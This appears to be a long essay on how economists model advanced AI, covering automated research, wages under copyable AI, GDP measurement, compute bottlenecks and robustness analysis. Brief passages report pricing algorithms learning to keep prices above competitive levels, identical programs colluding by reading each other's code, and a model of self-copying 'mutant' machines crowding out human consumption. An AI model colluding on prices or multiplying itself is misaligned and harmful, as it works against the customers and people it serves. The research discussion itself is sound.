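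GATE is the most complicated economic simulation of AI, but it omits automated research, partly because including it was mathematically awkward. Automated research could be one of AI's most important effects.

Paul Krugman described the same drawback in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, an essay from the 1990s, but still favoured formal models. In the 1940s and 1950s, development economists had a theory called the "big push". A single shoe factory in a poor country may fail because its workers spend most of their wages on other things. If many factories open together, their workers buy one another's products and all of them may succeed. The theory depends on factories producing more cheaply at large scale, and economists at the time had no good way to model markets with that feature. As economists came to insist on models, they largely forgot the idea.

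Krugman compares this with European maps of Africa. Early maps showed towns and rivers in the interior, based on travellers' reports, some of which were fanciful. As mapmakers became more careful, they stopped trusting such reports and left the interior blank, so for a long time higher standards reduced what Europeans knew about it.

In 1989, about four decades after economists first proposed the big push, Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built a formal model of it and showed that the argument fails in the simplest case. A factory that would lose money on its own also reduces total income, so opening it does nothing to help the others. The verbal version had hidden the need for a further premise, for example that factories pay higher wages than farms, which lets even an unprofitable factory add to demand.

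*Paul Krugman* (2018), a Club Troppo blog essay on Krugman's theory of international trade, questions whether formal models were the better choice. It says that John Hicks had advised economists to treat economies of scale informally, or with models fitted to a particular policy question. It argues that the formal models that came into use in the late 1970s were themselves full of ad hoc assumptions.

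The delay matters more for AI than it did for shoe factories. A field with another forty years to work can ignore what it can't yet model, but a government choosing a policy this year should give some weight to informal arguments about the effects that formal models omit.

### Choosing what to represent

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that nearly all the hard thinking in economic modelling goes into deciding what the symbols stand for, before anything is derived. A growth model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, which are comparatively trivial to solve. He thinks that economists often reach a conclusion by intuition and then choose assumptions that lead to it. An economist with a different intuition could have found a model with a different result, so the derivation supports the conclusion much less than it seems to, even if the conclusion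 is right and the assumptions are sensible.

Kulveit considers this especially serious for advanced AI, because familiar categories may stop fitting. For example, companies can own and copy AI systems like machines, but the systems learn and act like workers. He shows how a true theorem can then mislead. Some economists argue from comparative advantage that people will always have paid work, since even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. That person gains because their time is limited. A company that can start another copy of an AI system faces no such limit, only the cost of running the copy. The theorem still holds, but Kulveit points out that it would also hold if wages fell to a ten-thousandth of the legal minimum.

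The literature on automated research gives his charge some support. Davidson's team and Restrepo validly derived opposite conclusions about a singularity from different assumptions about feedbacks.

However, models sometimes surprise the people who build them. Even Potlogea and Ho did not expect GATE to show fast growth under partial automation, so they can hardly have chosen the equations to produce it. A derivation adds support when its result could have contradicted the author's view. Readers can judge this better if they know whether the author settled on the model before seeing the result, but authors rarely report this in published papers.

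It is also easier to answer or prove Kulveit's charge with a second model than with an essay. Restrepo and Davidson's team both wrote equations, so a reader needs only a few minutes to find the assumptions on which they disagree. Rodrik extends this into a general defence, arguing that economics should keep many models and learn which one suits a situation. Choosing the model requires judgement from outside the models, so Rodrik concedes Kulveit's main point about where the hard work is.

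### Theory as refutation

Trammell takes a position between the critics and the defenders. He told Epoch AI that economic theory is "primarily a destructive project", most useful for showing that something people thought was inevitable isn't. His example is the minimum wage. Many people say they know as economists that a higher minimum wage causes unemployment, because people buy less of anything that becomes more expensive. Trammell replies that people know that rule from shopping. Economic theory adds that the rule has exceptions, and only data can show whether a particular labour market is one of them.

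The one thing that rigour guarantees is enough for this role. To refute a claim that something *must* happen, an economist needs only one consistent model in which it doesn't, even an unrealistic one. Cartwright's objection doesn't apply here, because a counterexample doesn't have to hold outside the model.

Full automation might not raise measured economic growth. Statisticians calculate real growth as an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell suggests that a new good starts with a tiny share of spending, gains share as it becomes cheaper and people buy far more of it, and loses share once people have nearly as much as they want. Food has gone through all these stages. After full automation, people might spend very little on the goods that machines produce in almost limitless quantities, and most of their money on newer goods that are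 still difficult to make. If goods growing by 100% a year made up 2% of spending and goods growing by 2% made up the rest, measured growth would be about 4%.

Measured growth can also depend on the order of events. In a made-up example, Anna spends 90% of her income on wine and 10% on books, and Ben does the reverse. Anna has all the money for ten years, then Ben has it for the next ten. If wine output grows tenfold in the first decade and book output grows tenfold in the second, measured output rises 63-fold. If books come first, it rises only 1.6-fold. In both cases the country ends up with ten times as much wine and ten times as many books.

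So the claim is not necessarily true. That doesn't make slow measured growth likely, and Trammell would find it strange if such growth lasted indefinitely. But he thinks it could plausibly last for a while as the world visibly changed, and an official who relied on GDP figures would then notice the change late.

The claim that full automation must lower wages fails too, and Sytsma's Agent World equation is enough to show it. In a competitive market, firms pay a worker what one more worker would add to output:

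$$w=0.65\,A^{0.65}\left(\frac{K}{L+\omega N}\right)^{0.35}.$$

If AI agents make the effective workforce ten times as large and nothing else changes, wages fall by 55%. If other capital also grows tenfold, wages don't change. Any improvement in technology then raises them.

Changing one more premise makes this result less comforting. The example assumed that capital keeps up with the number of agents, but investors will buy other machines only if these earn as much as agents do. If investors divide their money so that returns are equal, the ratio in brackets falls in proportion to the cost of an agent. If that cost fell to 1% of today's level, wages would fall by 80%, and $A$ would have to rise about twelvefold to make up for it. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how quickly agents become cheaper compared with how quickly technology improves, and theory alone can't tell us which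 will happen.

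## Which false assumptions matter

The wage formula for Agent World assumes that firms compete perfectly and that every AI agent is equally productive. Both assumptions are false, and every other model covered so far makes an assumption that is just as false. To show that a model's conclusion is wrong, a critic therefore has to show both that an assumption is false and that the conclusion changes when a more realistic assumption replaces it.

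### Judging a model by its predictions

Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that economists shouldn't worry about whether their assumptions are realistic. A good billiards player shoots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls, so a theory that assumes he solves them will predict his shots well, even if he doesn't know the equations. Friedman thought economists could similarly assume that firms maximise profits exactly, as long as the resulting predictions are accurate.

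This test needs checkable predictions. Many exist for small changes in familiar markets, but none for an economy in which machines do most of the work. A model's past success doesn't help much either, because models that imply very different futures can fit the same past. The two versions of Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, with and without permanent human tasks, follow the same path for 75 years before growth explodes in one of them.

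Friedman accepted that a theory works only under some conditions. One of his examples, the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, works well for a dropped ball and badly for a feather. People learned this by dropping balls and feathers, but nobody can try out full automation beforehand, so anyone judging a model of it has to examine the model's assumptions.

### Three meanings of one sentence

In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, the philosopher Musgrave (1981) argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. An economist who writes "assume there is no foreign trade" may mean that trade affects her result too little to matter (a negligibility assumption), or that her model applies only to countries that hardly trade (a domain assumption). Or she may be leaving trade out to keep the argument simple, intending to restore it later (a heuristic assumption).

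Each needs a different defence. For a negligibility assumption, she has to show that trade has little effect. For a domain assumption, she has to check that the country in question trades very little. The defence of a heuristic assumption depends on the later version of the model, which may never appear. Frank Hindriks, another philosopher, later added tractability assumptions, without which nobody could solve the equations or work out a quantity that can't be observed directly. Many of the details Cartwright complains about are tractability assumptions.

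Readers can also mistake an assumption that limits a model's scope for a claim about the world. An economist might state clearly that her model covers only economies in which people own everything. If a minister then quotes her growth figure as a forecast for the 2040s, he is assuming that ownership by AI systems will be negligible, which she never claimed. Much of Kulveit's complaint about economic models is that people present narrow ones as complete analyses. He doesn't object to a narrow model if its limits are clearly marked.

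The economist Robert Sugden thinks that many models describe imaginary worlds rather than simplify the real one. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people from two groups live on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even when everyone would be content in a local minority, the board soon separates into large blocks. Sugden sees the checkerboard as an imaginary city that could have existed, not a rough map of Chicago. If segregation appears in many such cities, that is some reason to expect it in real ones. In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, Sugden (2009) prefers this account to the view that models isolate the tendencies of single causes.

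An imaginary world has to be credible for this to work. The University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, a teaching text, quotes Sugden's requirement that the assumptions fit together and fit what people know about real causes. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, agrees that the step from the model to reality depends on a significant similarity between the two. People disagree about whether models of advanced AI have this similarity. An economy in which firms rent AI systems as tools looks credible to someone who has studied tractors and spreadsheets, but not to someone who expects AI systems to run the firms. It is easier to check whether assumptions fit together, and in some popular arguments about AI they don't.

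### The usual assumptions, sorted

Most growth models of AI share the assumptions below. Economists rarely say which kind of assumption they are making, so the middle column gives the kind that best fits how they usually use each one.

| Assumption | Usual kind | Conclusion that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are capital and people are labour | Domain: tools that need an operator | Wages rise as firms add machines |
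| Only people own and consume | Domain: AI systems without money or goals of their own | Higher output makes people better off |
| Preferences are stable | Negligibility | What people buy shows what is good for them |
| Property rights hold | Domain: a state that enforces them | People without wages can live on shares or public funds |
| Markets are competitive | Tractability | Workers earn what they add, and cost savings reach customers |
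| Firms and agents can be counted | Negligibility | A market with many sellers has low prices |
| No catastrophe interrupts growth | Heuristic: restored in separate models | Faster growth is always worth having |
| Real GDP measures what matters | Negligibility | Slow measured growth means that little has changed |

Kulveit illustrates the danger of relying on many assumptions with ten that each have a 60% chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. This example treats the whole analysis as ruined if any assumption is false, but a false assumption usually invalidates only some of the conclusions. If AI systems came to own companies, a projection of household living standards would fail, but a projection of total output might still hold.

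### Dividing work differently

The economist Jakub Growiec drops the division between capital and labour in his hardware-software framework, set out in several papers and a 2022 book. In this framework, production requires both physical action, which comes from muscles and machines, and information processing, which comes from brains and programs. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but neither category can replace the other.

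In a model with only capital and labour, steam engines and AI systems both count simply as capital. But steam engines replace physical work and make mental work more valuable, whereas AI systems replace mental work and make anything that can do physical work more valuable, including robots and people. The difference matters for the next decade because office work could become cheap long before there are enough robots to do the physical work. Benzell raised the same problem with GATE.

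### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Kulveit objects that comparative advantage can keep people in work without keeping their wages up. Suppose an AI system can check 100 contracts or write 100 letters in an hour, while a person can check one contract or write ten letters. The AI is 100 times faster at contracts but only ten times faster at letters, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters.

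If there is only one such system and each contract it checks is worth \$5, an hour of its time is worth \$500, because it can check 100 contracts an hour. A person who writes ten letters an hour saves the AI six minutes, in which it can check ten more contracts. A firm would therefore pay that person up to \$50 an hour, even though the AI writes letters ten times as fast.

Now suppose the firm can run another copy of the system for \$1 an hour. The copy writes 100 letters in that hour, so the person's ten letters are worth at most ten cents. The person should still write letters, because an hour spent checking a contract would be worth only one cent. The theorem correctly predicts who does what, but it sets no minimum for the wage.

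One formula covers both cases. If another hour of AI time costs $c$, and a person produces $h$ units in an hour where the AI produces $a$, the wage can't exceed

$$w_{\max}=c\times\frac{h}{a}.$$

The letter-writer's wage can be at most \$50 if $c=\$500$, and at most ten cents if $c=\$1$, so the argument about future wages is largely about $c$. While chips are scarce, $c$ is whatever the next-best user would pay for them, and wages could stay high for years. As companies build more chips, $c$ falls towards the cost of making and powering them. Kulveit points out that some economists combine incompatible assumptions. They treat AI as capital that firms can copy, yet rely on comparative advantage as if the AI's time were permanently scarce.

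At ten cents an hour, even the small costs of explaining the work, waiting for it and checking it can prevent the job from existing. Kulveit compares this to the situation of five-year-olds, whom employers don't hire even though the theorem applies to them too.

The ceiling disappears where customers insist on a person, because no AI can supply the service and $a$ is zero. Many artists still pay live models although photographs cost almost nothing. How many people could earn a living this way depends on what customers want and how much money they have, and comparative advantage doesn't determine either.

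The theorem guarantees that people gain from trading with the owners of AI, but only compared with not trading at all. People who kept their own land, tools and energy could at least live as they would have without AI. If the owners of AI had outbid them for those things, they might live very badly without trade, and gaining from trade might still leave them badly off.

### Who owns and who buys

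Kulveit criticised economists for assuming that only people consume and that their preferences are stable. A broadly sympathetic reader asked for an example of a published model whose conclusion fails once AI systems can be consumers or can change what people want. The reader thought predictions of explosive growth, or of a falling share of income for workers, would still hold under both changes.

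Kulveit replied that he hadn't wanted to make the discussion an attack on particular papers, but he named two, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* and Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He linked to critiques of them by an AI model, which he largely endorsed. He gave the central assumptions of Acemoglu's paper roughly a one in a thousand chance of holding, and those of Trammell's roughly one in a hundred. This only partly answers the question, because the reader asked about a different fault from unlikely assumptions. Kulveit also named Korinek as an economist who avoids such mistakes.

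*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a chapter of the NBER volume, gives a better example. According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. In a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and people consume nothing.

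So the reader was right that a growth forecast can still hold, since this result doesn't require output to fall. But the conclusion that growth benefits people, which is usually why governments care about growth, fails completely. The model is a counterexample to the theorem and is little evidence of how likely this outcome is. Buyers who noticed that their machines were multiplying without producing anything would presumably try to stop them.

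The rule that only people consume also affects measured GDP. National accounts treat a household's electricity as consumption and a data centre's as an input to production. If the law allowed AI systems to own money and buy their own electricity, statisticians might count that electricity as consumption, and GDP would rise without any physical change.

Someone also has to buy what the machines produce. Growth models usually assume that the economy sells everything it can make. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas drops this assumption. He lets demand determine output, and supposes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar while owners of capital, who already have most of what they want, spend 20 cents. If $B$ is the spending that doesn't depend on income and $m$ is the share of an extra dollar that people spend on average, output is

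$$Y=\frac{B}{1-m}.$$

At first workers receive 60% of income, so $m$ is 0.62. With $B=38$, output is 100. Then AI cuts the workers' share to 5%, which lowers $m$ to 0.235. Lower prices raise $B$ only to 40, because people can use only so many more goods. Output falls to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

In this version, the money that owners save disappears from the economy. When Imas adds investment, output still falls if interest rates can't drop far enough for companies to borrow all the savings. But he considers the necessary conditions too extreme, because people have always found new things to want and governments would probably redistribute income before output collapsed. His doubt that companies would borrow all the savings looks weakest during the transition, when they would want enormous sums for chips and robots. In GATE, the planner would invest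 a quarter of world output in AI. Weak demand could still slow growth without reversing it, and models that leave demand out cannot show this.

### Preferences, property and competition

Economists usually value goods by what people choose to pay for them. This method makes less sense if sellers can change what people want. Parents can often change a young child's wishes just by explaining the consequences, and the law protects children from adults who would exploit this. Kulveit thinks people may be in a similar position when dealing with AI systems much more capable than they are.

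An AI system that shops for someone can also fail to reflect their preferences. Hadfield and Koh explain that random mistakes by millions of shopping agents would roughly cancel out, leaving prices as a reasonable guide to what people want, but the mistakes would add up if the agents shared a bias towards one online marketplace. They also describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for a suitable match for their owner. When people differ in enough ways, small errors in the clones make this search worse for the owner than meeting just two people in person.

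Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician, makes a broader version of this point in the Australian Treasury lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), arguing that AI weakens many of the signals economists depend on. For example, students can now hand in essays they didn't write, so a degree may be weaker evidence of what its holder can do. If so, economists who split growth into better-qualified labour and TFP would credit workers with skills they lack, and would therefore mismeasure TFP too.

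Most plans for a world without wages depend on property rights. Imas suggests a public investment fund, like Alaska's, that would give everyone a share of the income from capital. The fund's safety would depend on the government behind it. Trammell said in his interview with Epoch AI that rulers who no longer needed their population's support to equip their security forces might find dictatorship more stable. A growth model that takes property rights as given can't be used to assess this risk, even though the risk might determine whether most people receive anything.

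Competition is easier to study because pricing software already exists. In the experiments that Hadfield and Koh review, independent algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Evidence from German petrol stations, which began using such software in 2017, suggests the same effect. If profit margins stay high, customers would not receive some of AI's cost savings, and workers would earn less than they add to output.

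AI also makes it harder to count competitors, because copies of one AI model might set the prices in a thousand seemingly independent shops. Programs that can read each other's code can also cooperate in ways that people can't. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so standard theory predicts that both will. But two identical programs can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program's code is identical to mine", and then both cooperate. This is useful when they are dividing up a job, but it hurts customers when they are setting prices.

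### What real GDP can miss

The example of wine and books showed that measured growth can depend on the order in which goods improve. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains when this happens. In symbols, the weighted average that statisticians use for real growth is

$$g=\sum_i \sigma_i\,g_i,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the share of spending that goes to good $i$ and $g_i$ is the growth of its quantity. If everyone had the same tastes, and someone with twice the income bought exactly twice as much of everything, the order wouldn't matter and higher real GDP would always make people better off. Economists call such tastes homothetic. Real tastes are different, since richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food.

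Trammell imagines a country that produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. As people get enough food, they spend more of their money on music. Economic growth falls to 3% when music takes half of all spending and eventually approaches 1%, even though everyone has as much food as before, plus the music.

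If all the musicians then retired, measured output would fall further. The country would have the same goods as a neighbour that had never had musicians, but its measured growth since the start would be much lower. Anyone comparing the two figures would conclude that the neighbour had made more progress.

In Trammell's most extreme example, every good eventually becomes free and growth never speeds up. Books work a little like this. The *Canterbury Tales* already costs nothing online, so readers spend their money on newer titles. Let $i$ be the number of years until a good becomes free, and suppose that people start buying it one year before that date. With the tastes he assumes, the good's weight in total spending and the growth rate of its quantity are

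$$4\,i\ln\frac{1}{i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{i\ln(1/i)}.$$

As a good nears the date when it becomes free, its quantity grows faster, but its share of spending shrinks in proportion, so the growth rate multiplied by the share is always 4. Output therefore grows at a steady 400% a year even as more goods become free.

The 400% comes from the one-year cycle. If each good took a century to go from its first sale to being free, the same equations would give growth of 4% a year, which would look ordinary in official statistics. Trammell suspects that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

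Better statistics would not solve this problem, because the quartets would lower measured growth even if statisticians observed everything perfectly. Better methods do count goods that the statistics miss or undervalue. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives the example of computers, whose prices statisticians adjust for quality. By their measure, a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model cost about three-quarters less in 2018. Economists who apply similar adjustments to AI find that its real output has grown much faster than spending on it. Economists can also survey people about how much money they would accept to give up free software.

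GDP has a good record in other respects, since people are usually better off in countries and decades with higher GDP. But that record comes from comparing actual places and periods, so it is little help to a forecaster comparing possible futures. Friedman's test has the same problem when economists apply it to models of AI.

None of this makes slow growth the most likely result of full automation. If robots could make everything, including more robots, and people wanted only more of the same goods, output would grow as fast as robots could multiply. Trammell thinks that rate could be enormous, since an octopus can produce 250,000 offspring in a year. But he also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, will permanently hold growth down before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Overall, he gives about even odds that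 measured growth will never exceed ten times its present rate. He stresses that these are rough judgements, and they are slightly less bullish than the view he gave Epoch AI.

Officials need to decide what else to watch. Valuing everything at a past year's prices would be worse. The first transistors cost hundreds of dollars or more, so at those prices today's chips would be worth more than the rest of the economy combined. Trammell doubts that any single number is enough. He suggests tracking energy use to measure how fast an economy consumes natural resources, and using a measure based on interest rates and what people will pay for safety as a guide to how well off they are.

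Capital's share of income would be more useful for decisions about wages and benefits. A parliament that disagreed about whether AI will replace most workers could agree now on payments that begin only if that share passes 80%. Trammell also told Epoch AI about a version for single products, which traces each dollar of sales back through every supplier and splits it between owners and workers. If the owners' share of a product reached 100%, the product would be made without any human work. For American semiconductors, the owners' share has stayed at about half, though the figures come out only every five years.

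## Uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

A payment that begins when capital's share of income passes 80% works whichever forecast is right. Most decisions can't wait for such a trigger, so officials have to judge how wrong a model's answer could be. The numbers in the equations may be wrong, or the equations themselves may be. Economists call the second problem structural uncertainty.

Modellers usually check uncertain numbers with a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the inputs across their plausible ranges and record how much the answer changes. Sytsma did this with 1,000 random draws and learned which of his guesses mattered most. But every draw used the same equations, so the analysis could not reveal a fault in them. GATE's website has the same limitation, because users cannot turn off the assumption that more computing automates more tasks.

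### Whether computing can replace researchers

If an AI laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, how much faster would it progress? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from the laboratories' past behaviour. They start from the idea production function and make research effort $R$ out of two inputs, computing for experiments $K$ and the work of people or AI researchers $L$. With equal weights on the two, their equation is

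$$R=\left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{s-1}{s}}+\tfrac12 L^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right)^{\frac{s}{s-1}},$$

where $s$ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The critical value is 1. Above it, the condition for explosive progress is the earlier one, $\lambda>\beta$. Below it, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers there are. Progress can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves, in which case a fixed number of human researchers would eventually have set off the explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible.

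The table shows what the equation implies for a laboratory that starts with one unit of each input and keeps its computing fixed.

| Elasticity $s$ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | Research effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 7 times | about 300 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |

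Crossing the critical value changes the distant future much more than the next few years. At an elasticity of 0.89 there is a ceiling, but it is so high that a laboratory with a hundred times as many researchers does nearly as well as it would at 1. For a ten-year plan, the difference between 0.5 and 0.89 matters more than the difference between 0.89 and 1.

To estimate $s$, Whitfill and Wu assumed that laboratories keep their costs down by buying more of whichever input becomes relatively cheap. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory should use about $s$% more computing per researcher. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 yearly observations, although the years they list add up to 25. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and laboratories used far more of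 it per person. The resulting estimate of $s$ is 2.58, well above the critical value.

Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces computing as an input with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. They made this change because a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test it on something close to the largest models. As those models grow, each test takes more computing, and the same chips can run fewer tests. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

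| Data used | Estimate with computing as the input | Estimate with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All observations, computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar. That is true of the second column of estimates but not quite of the first, where calculating computing prices differently moves the estimate to the other side of 1. The margins of error around 0.89 and 1.49 both include 1.

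The two economists had little data. Their only source for research computing was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. As a result, the number of frontier experiments a laboratory can run never changes in their data, and all the variation comes from prices and staff numbers. They say this could make their second estimate badly wrong. They also had to guess many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements.

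The differences between the table's rows reflect uncertainty about a number, which better data would reduce, while the differences between its columns reflect uncertainty about the model's structure. Someone who used only the first version could try every subset of the data without learning that a different assumption about what research requires leads to the opposite conclusion.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments must grow with training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves these bottlenecks out and models only how far AI can replace human thinking. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include computing for experiments, computing to run AI researchers, and data. Each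 is another reason a more capable AI system might speed up research less than expected. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, which would avoid inferring the elasticity from what laboratories chose to buy.

The example also shows why modellers should vary several inputs together. Changing $\lambda$ can determine whether progress explodes when $s$ is 2, but not when $s$ is 0.5. Someone who fixed $s$ at 0.5 and varied only $\lambda$ would wrongly conclude that $\lambda$ never affects whether progress explodes.

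### A wage effect that changes sign

Forecasts of wages can depend on a single elasticity in the same way. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy of workers and retirees in which firms invest separately in ordinary capital and AI capital. Better AI lowers the demand for workers by taking over some tasks, but it also raises that demand by making production as a whole more efficient. If the elasticity between labour and AI is below a certain threshold, the efficiency effect is larger and wages rise, while above the threshold they fall.

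A simpler version shows where such a threshold comes from. Take the production function $Y=K^{0.35}L^{0.65}$ and replace $L$ with a combination $X$ of people and AI whose elasticity of substitution is $e$. If the number of workers and the amount of other capital stay fixed, wages are proportional to

$$X^{\frac1e-0.35}.$$

Wages therefore rise with better AI if $e$ is below 1/0.35, or about 2.9. When AI makes $X$ ten times as large, wages rise by 41% if $e$ is 2, fall by 29% if it is 5, and fall by 55% if AI and people are perfect substitutes, as in Sytsma's Agent World.

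Yango considers the fall in wages empirically implausible because it requires an elasticity well above standard estimates. But those estimates can only reflect past automation. They are a reasonable guide to AI that helps with parts of a job, but a poor one to AI that does the whole job. In Yango's model, better AI also raises the return on capital, and he proves that this result doesn't depend on households' preferences. An investor interested in returns could therefore rely on the model somewhat more than a trade union concerned with wages.

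### Agreement between false models

When a model's structure is uncertain, modellers should compare it with models that use different equations. The biologist Richard Levins gave the best-known argument for this. A faithful model of interacting species might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, some taking a lifetime each, and nobody would understand the answer. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) instead proposed studying the same problem with several simple models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If they all lead to a similar result, which Levins called a robust theorem, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

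His example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats, from another with a continuous range of environments, and from a third that included simple genetics, which the first two ignored.

Levins also described a result that only looked robust. In a standard equation for population growth, species that breed faster have smaller populations on average. A colleague found the same in a quite different model of many predators and prey. But both models contained an unintended assumption that a species that grows quickly when it is scarce also dies off quickly when it is too numerous. Adding outside predators to the standard equation can reverse the result. For example, if the environment can support 1,000 animals and predators remove 10% of the population each year, a species with a natural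 growth rate of 20% settles at 500 animals, and one with a rate of 50% settles at 800.

In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defend the same practice in economics. Every economic model has a core, which describes the mechanism its author cares about, and tractability assumptions, which make the equations solvable. The philosophers argue that if a result survives a change in the tractability assumptions, we have more reason to think it comes from the core.

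They illustrate this with Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey like an iceberg, so he didn't have to model a transport industry. Other economists later assumed instead that transport costs rise in proportion to distance, and also changed how consumers value variety. Industry still gathered in one place when transport was cheap and large factories were more efficient. But when they made farm goods expensive to move, industry stayed spread out. This identified a real cause that Krugman had left out, the cost of moving farm goods.

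### Whether the models are independent

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models are more independent. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and consults three models that each give the right answer 70% of the time. If the models' errors are independent and all three support the claim, its probability rises to 93%. If all three take their answer from the same assumption, they count as one model and the probability rises only to 70%.

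Critics think the second case is the usual one. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober suggested in 1993 that a robust result might reflect something the models share rather than a fact about the world. In *Buyer beware* (2011), Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, which they think can help discover hypotheses but not confirm them. Economists draw their alternative assumptions from the same toolbox, so the alternatives may all mislead in the same direction, and some false assumptions always remain untested.

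Kuorikoski and his co-authors replied in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). They agree that comparing models provides no new data and helps only if the models' core assumptions are reasonably realistic. They reject the demand that every false assumption be tested, because no model could meet it. They consider two simplifications independent enough if economists have no reason to expect both to distort the result in the same way. They add that economists gain prestige by showing that a rival's result is fragile, so someone usually tries. They partly share the worry about a common framework, and write that robustness analysis cannot help a field that never questions its core assumptions.

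*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, another defence of the method, separates two easily confused questions: whether a result follows from the core of the models, and whether it can be used to explain or predict events. Models that share a core can provide good evidence on the first question but hardly any on the second.

Most of the growth models of AI covered so far use at least one of three components, and each component has a weakness that would affect all the models built on it.

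| Shared component | Some of the models that use it | A fault that would affect all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks combined with a constant elasticity | Jones and Tonetti, GATE, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Firms reorganise work, so the elasticity changes |
| Idea production function with constant exponents | Davidson and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu | Extra researchers stop speeding up progress beyond some point |
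| Curve from computing to automation | Davidson's 2023 model, GATE | More computing stops automating more tasks |

Several models in the first row show bottlenecks limiting the gains from partial automation, but their agreement is close to a single result, because the equation they share implies it whenever the elasticity is below 1. Jones and Tonetti's observation that computer owners' share of income has fallen is better evidence of bottlenecks, because it comes from data and could have turned out differently.

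The claim that growth explodes once machines can do all work has been tested more widely. It holds in Hanson's 2001 model, Jones and Tonetti's simulations and Davidson's model, which describe the spread of automation in different ways. But it fails in Restrepo's model, where better technology doesn't increase the supply of computing. So the claim needs another premise about feedback, just as Krugman's result needed one about farm goods. Forecasters can look for evidence on that premise.

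For a more independent check, economists could make more use of simulations that follow many separate firms and people, each with its own rules of behaviour, as Kuorikoski and colleagues suggest. These simulations also make many false assumptions. But if bottlenecks still held back output when simulated firms could redesign their work as AI improved, that result would no longer depend on a fixed elasticity.

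### The chance that the model is wrong

An official who has to act needs a way to allow for structural doubt that remains after all these checks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide one. They were concerned with the safety of particle colliders, for which physicists had calculated extremely small chances of disaster. A calculation like this gives the chance of an event on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the event and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the overall chance is

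$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose a growth model gives a 0.1% chance that world output will grow by 30% a year at some point in the next decade. An official thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong and, if it is, a 15% chance of such growth. The total is

$$0.001\times0.8+0.15\times0.2=0.0308,$$

or about 3.1%, which is 31 times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the modeller worked for another year and cut the 0.1% to 0.01%, the total would still be 3.0%. If the official instead found good reason to halve the chance that the model is wrong, it would fall to 1.6%.

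The correction matters most when a model gives an extreme probability. The same doubts would have lowered a modelled 30% chance of explosive growth only to 27%, but a 99% chance to 82%.

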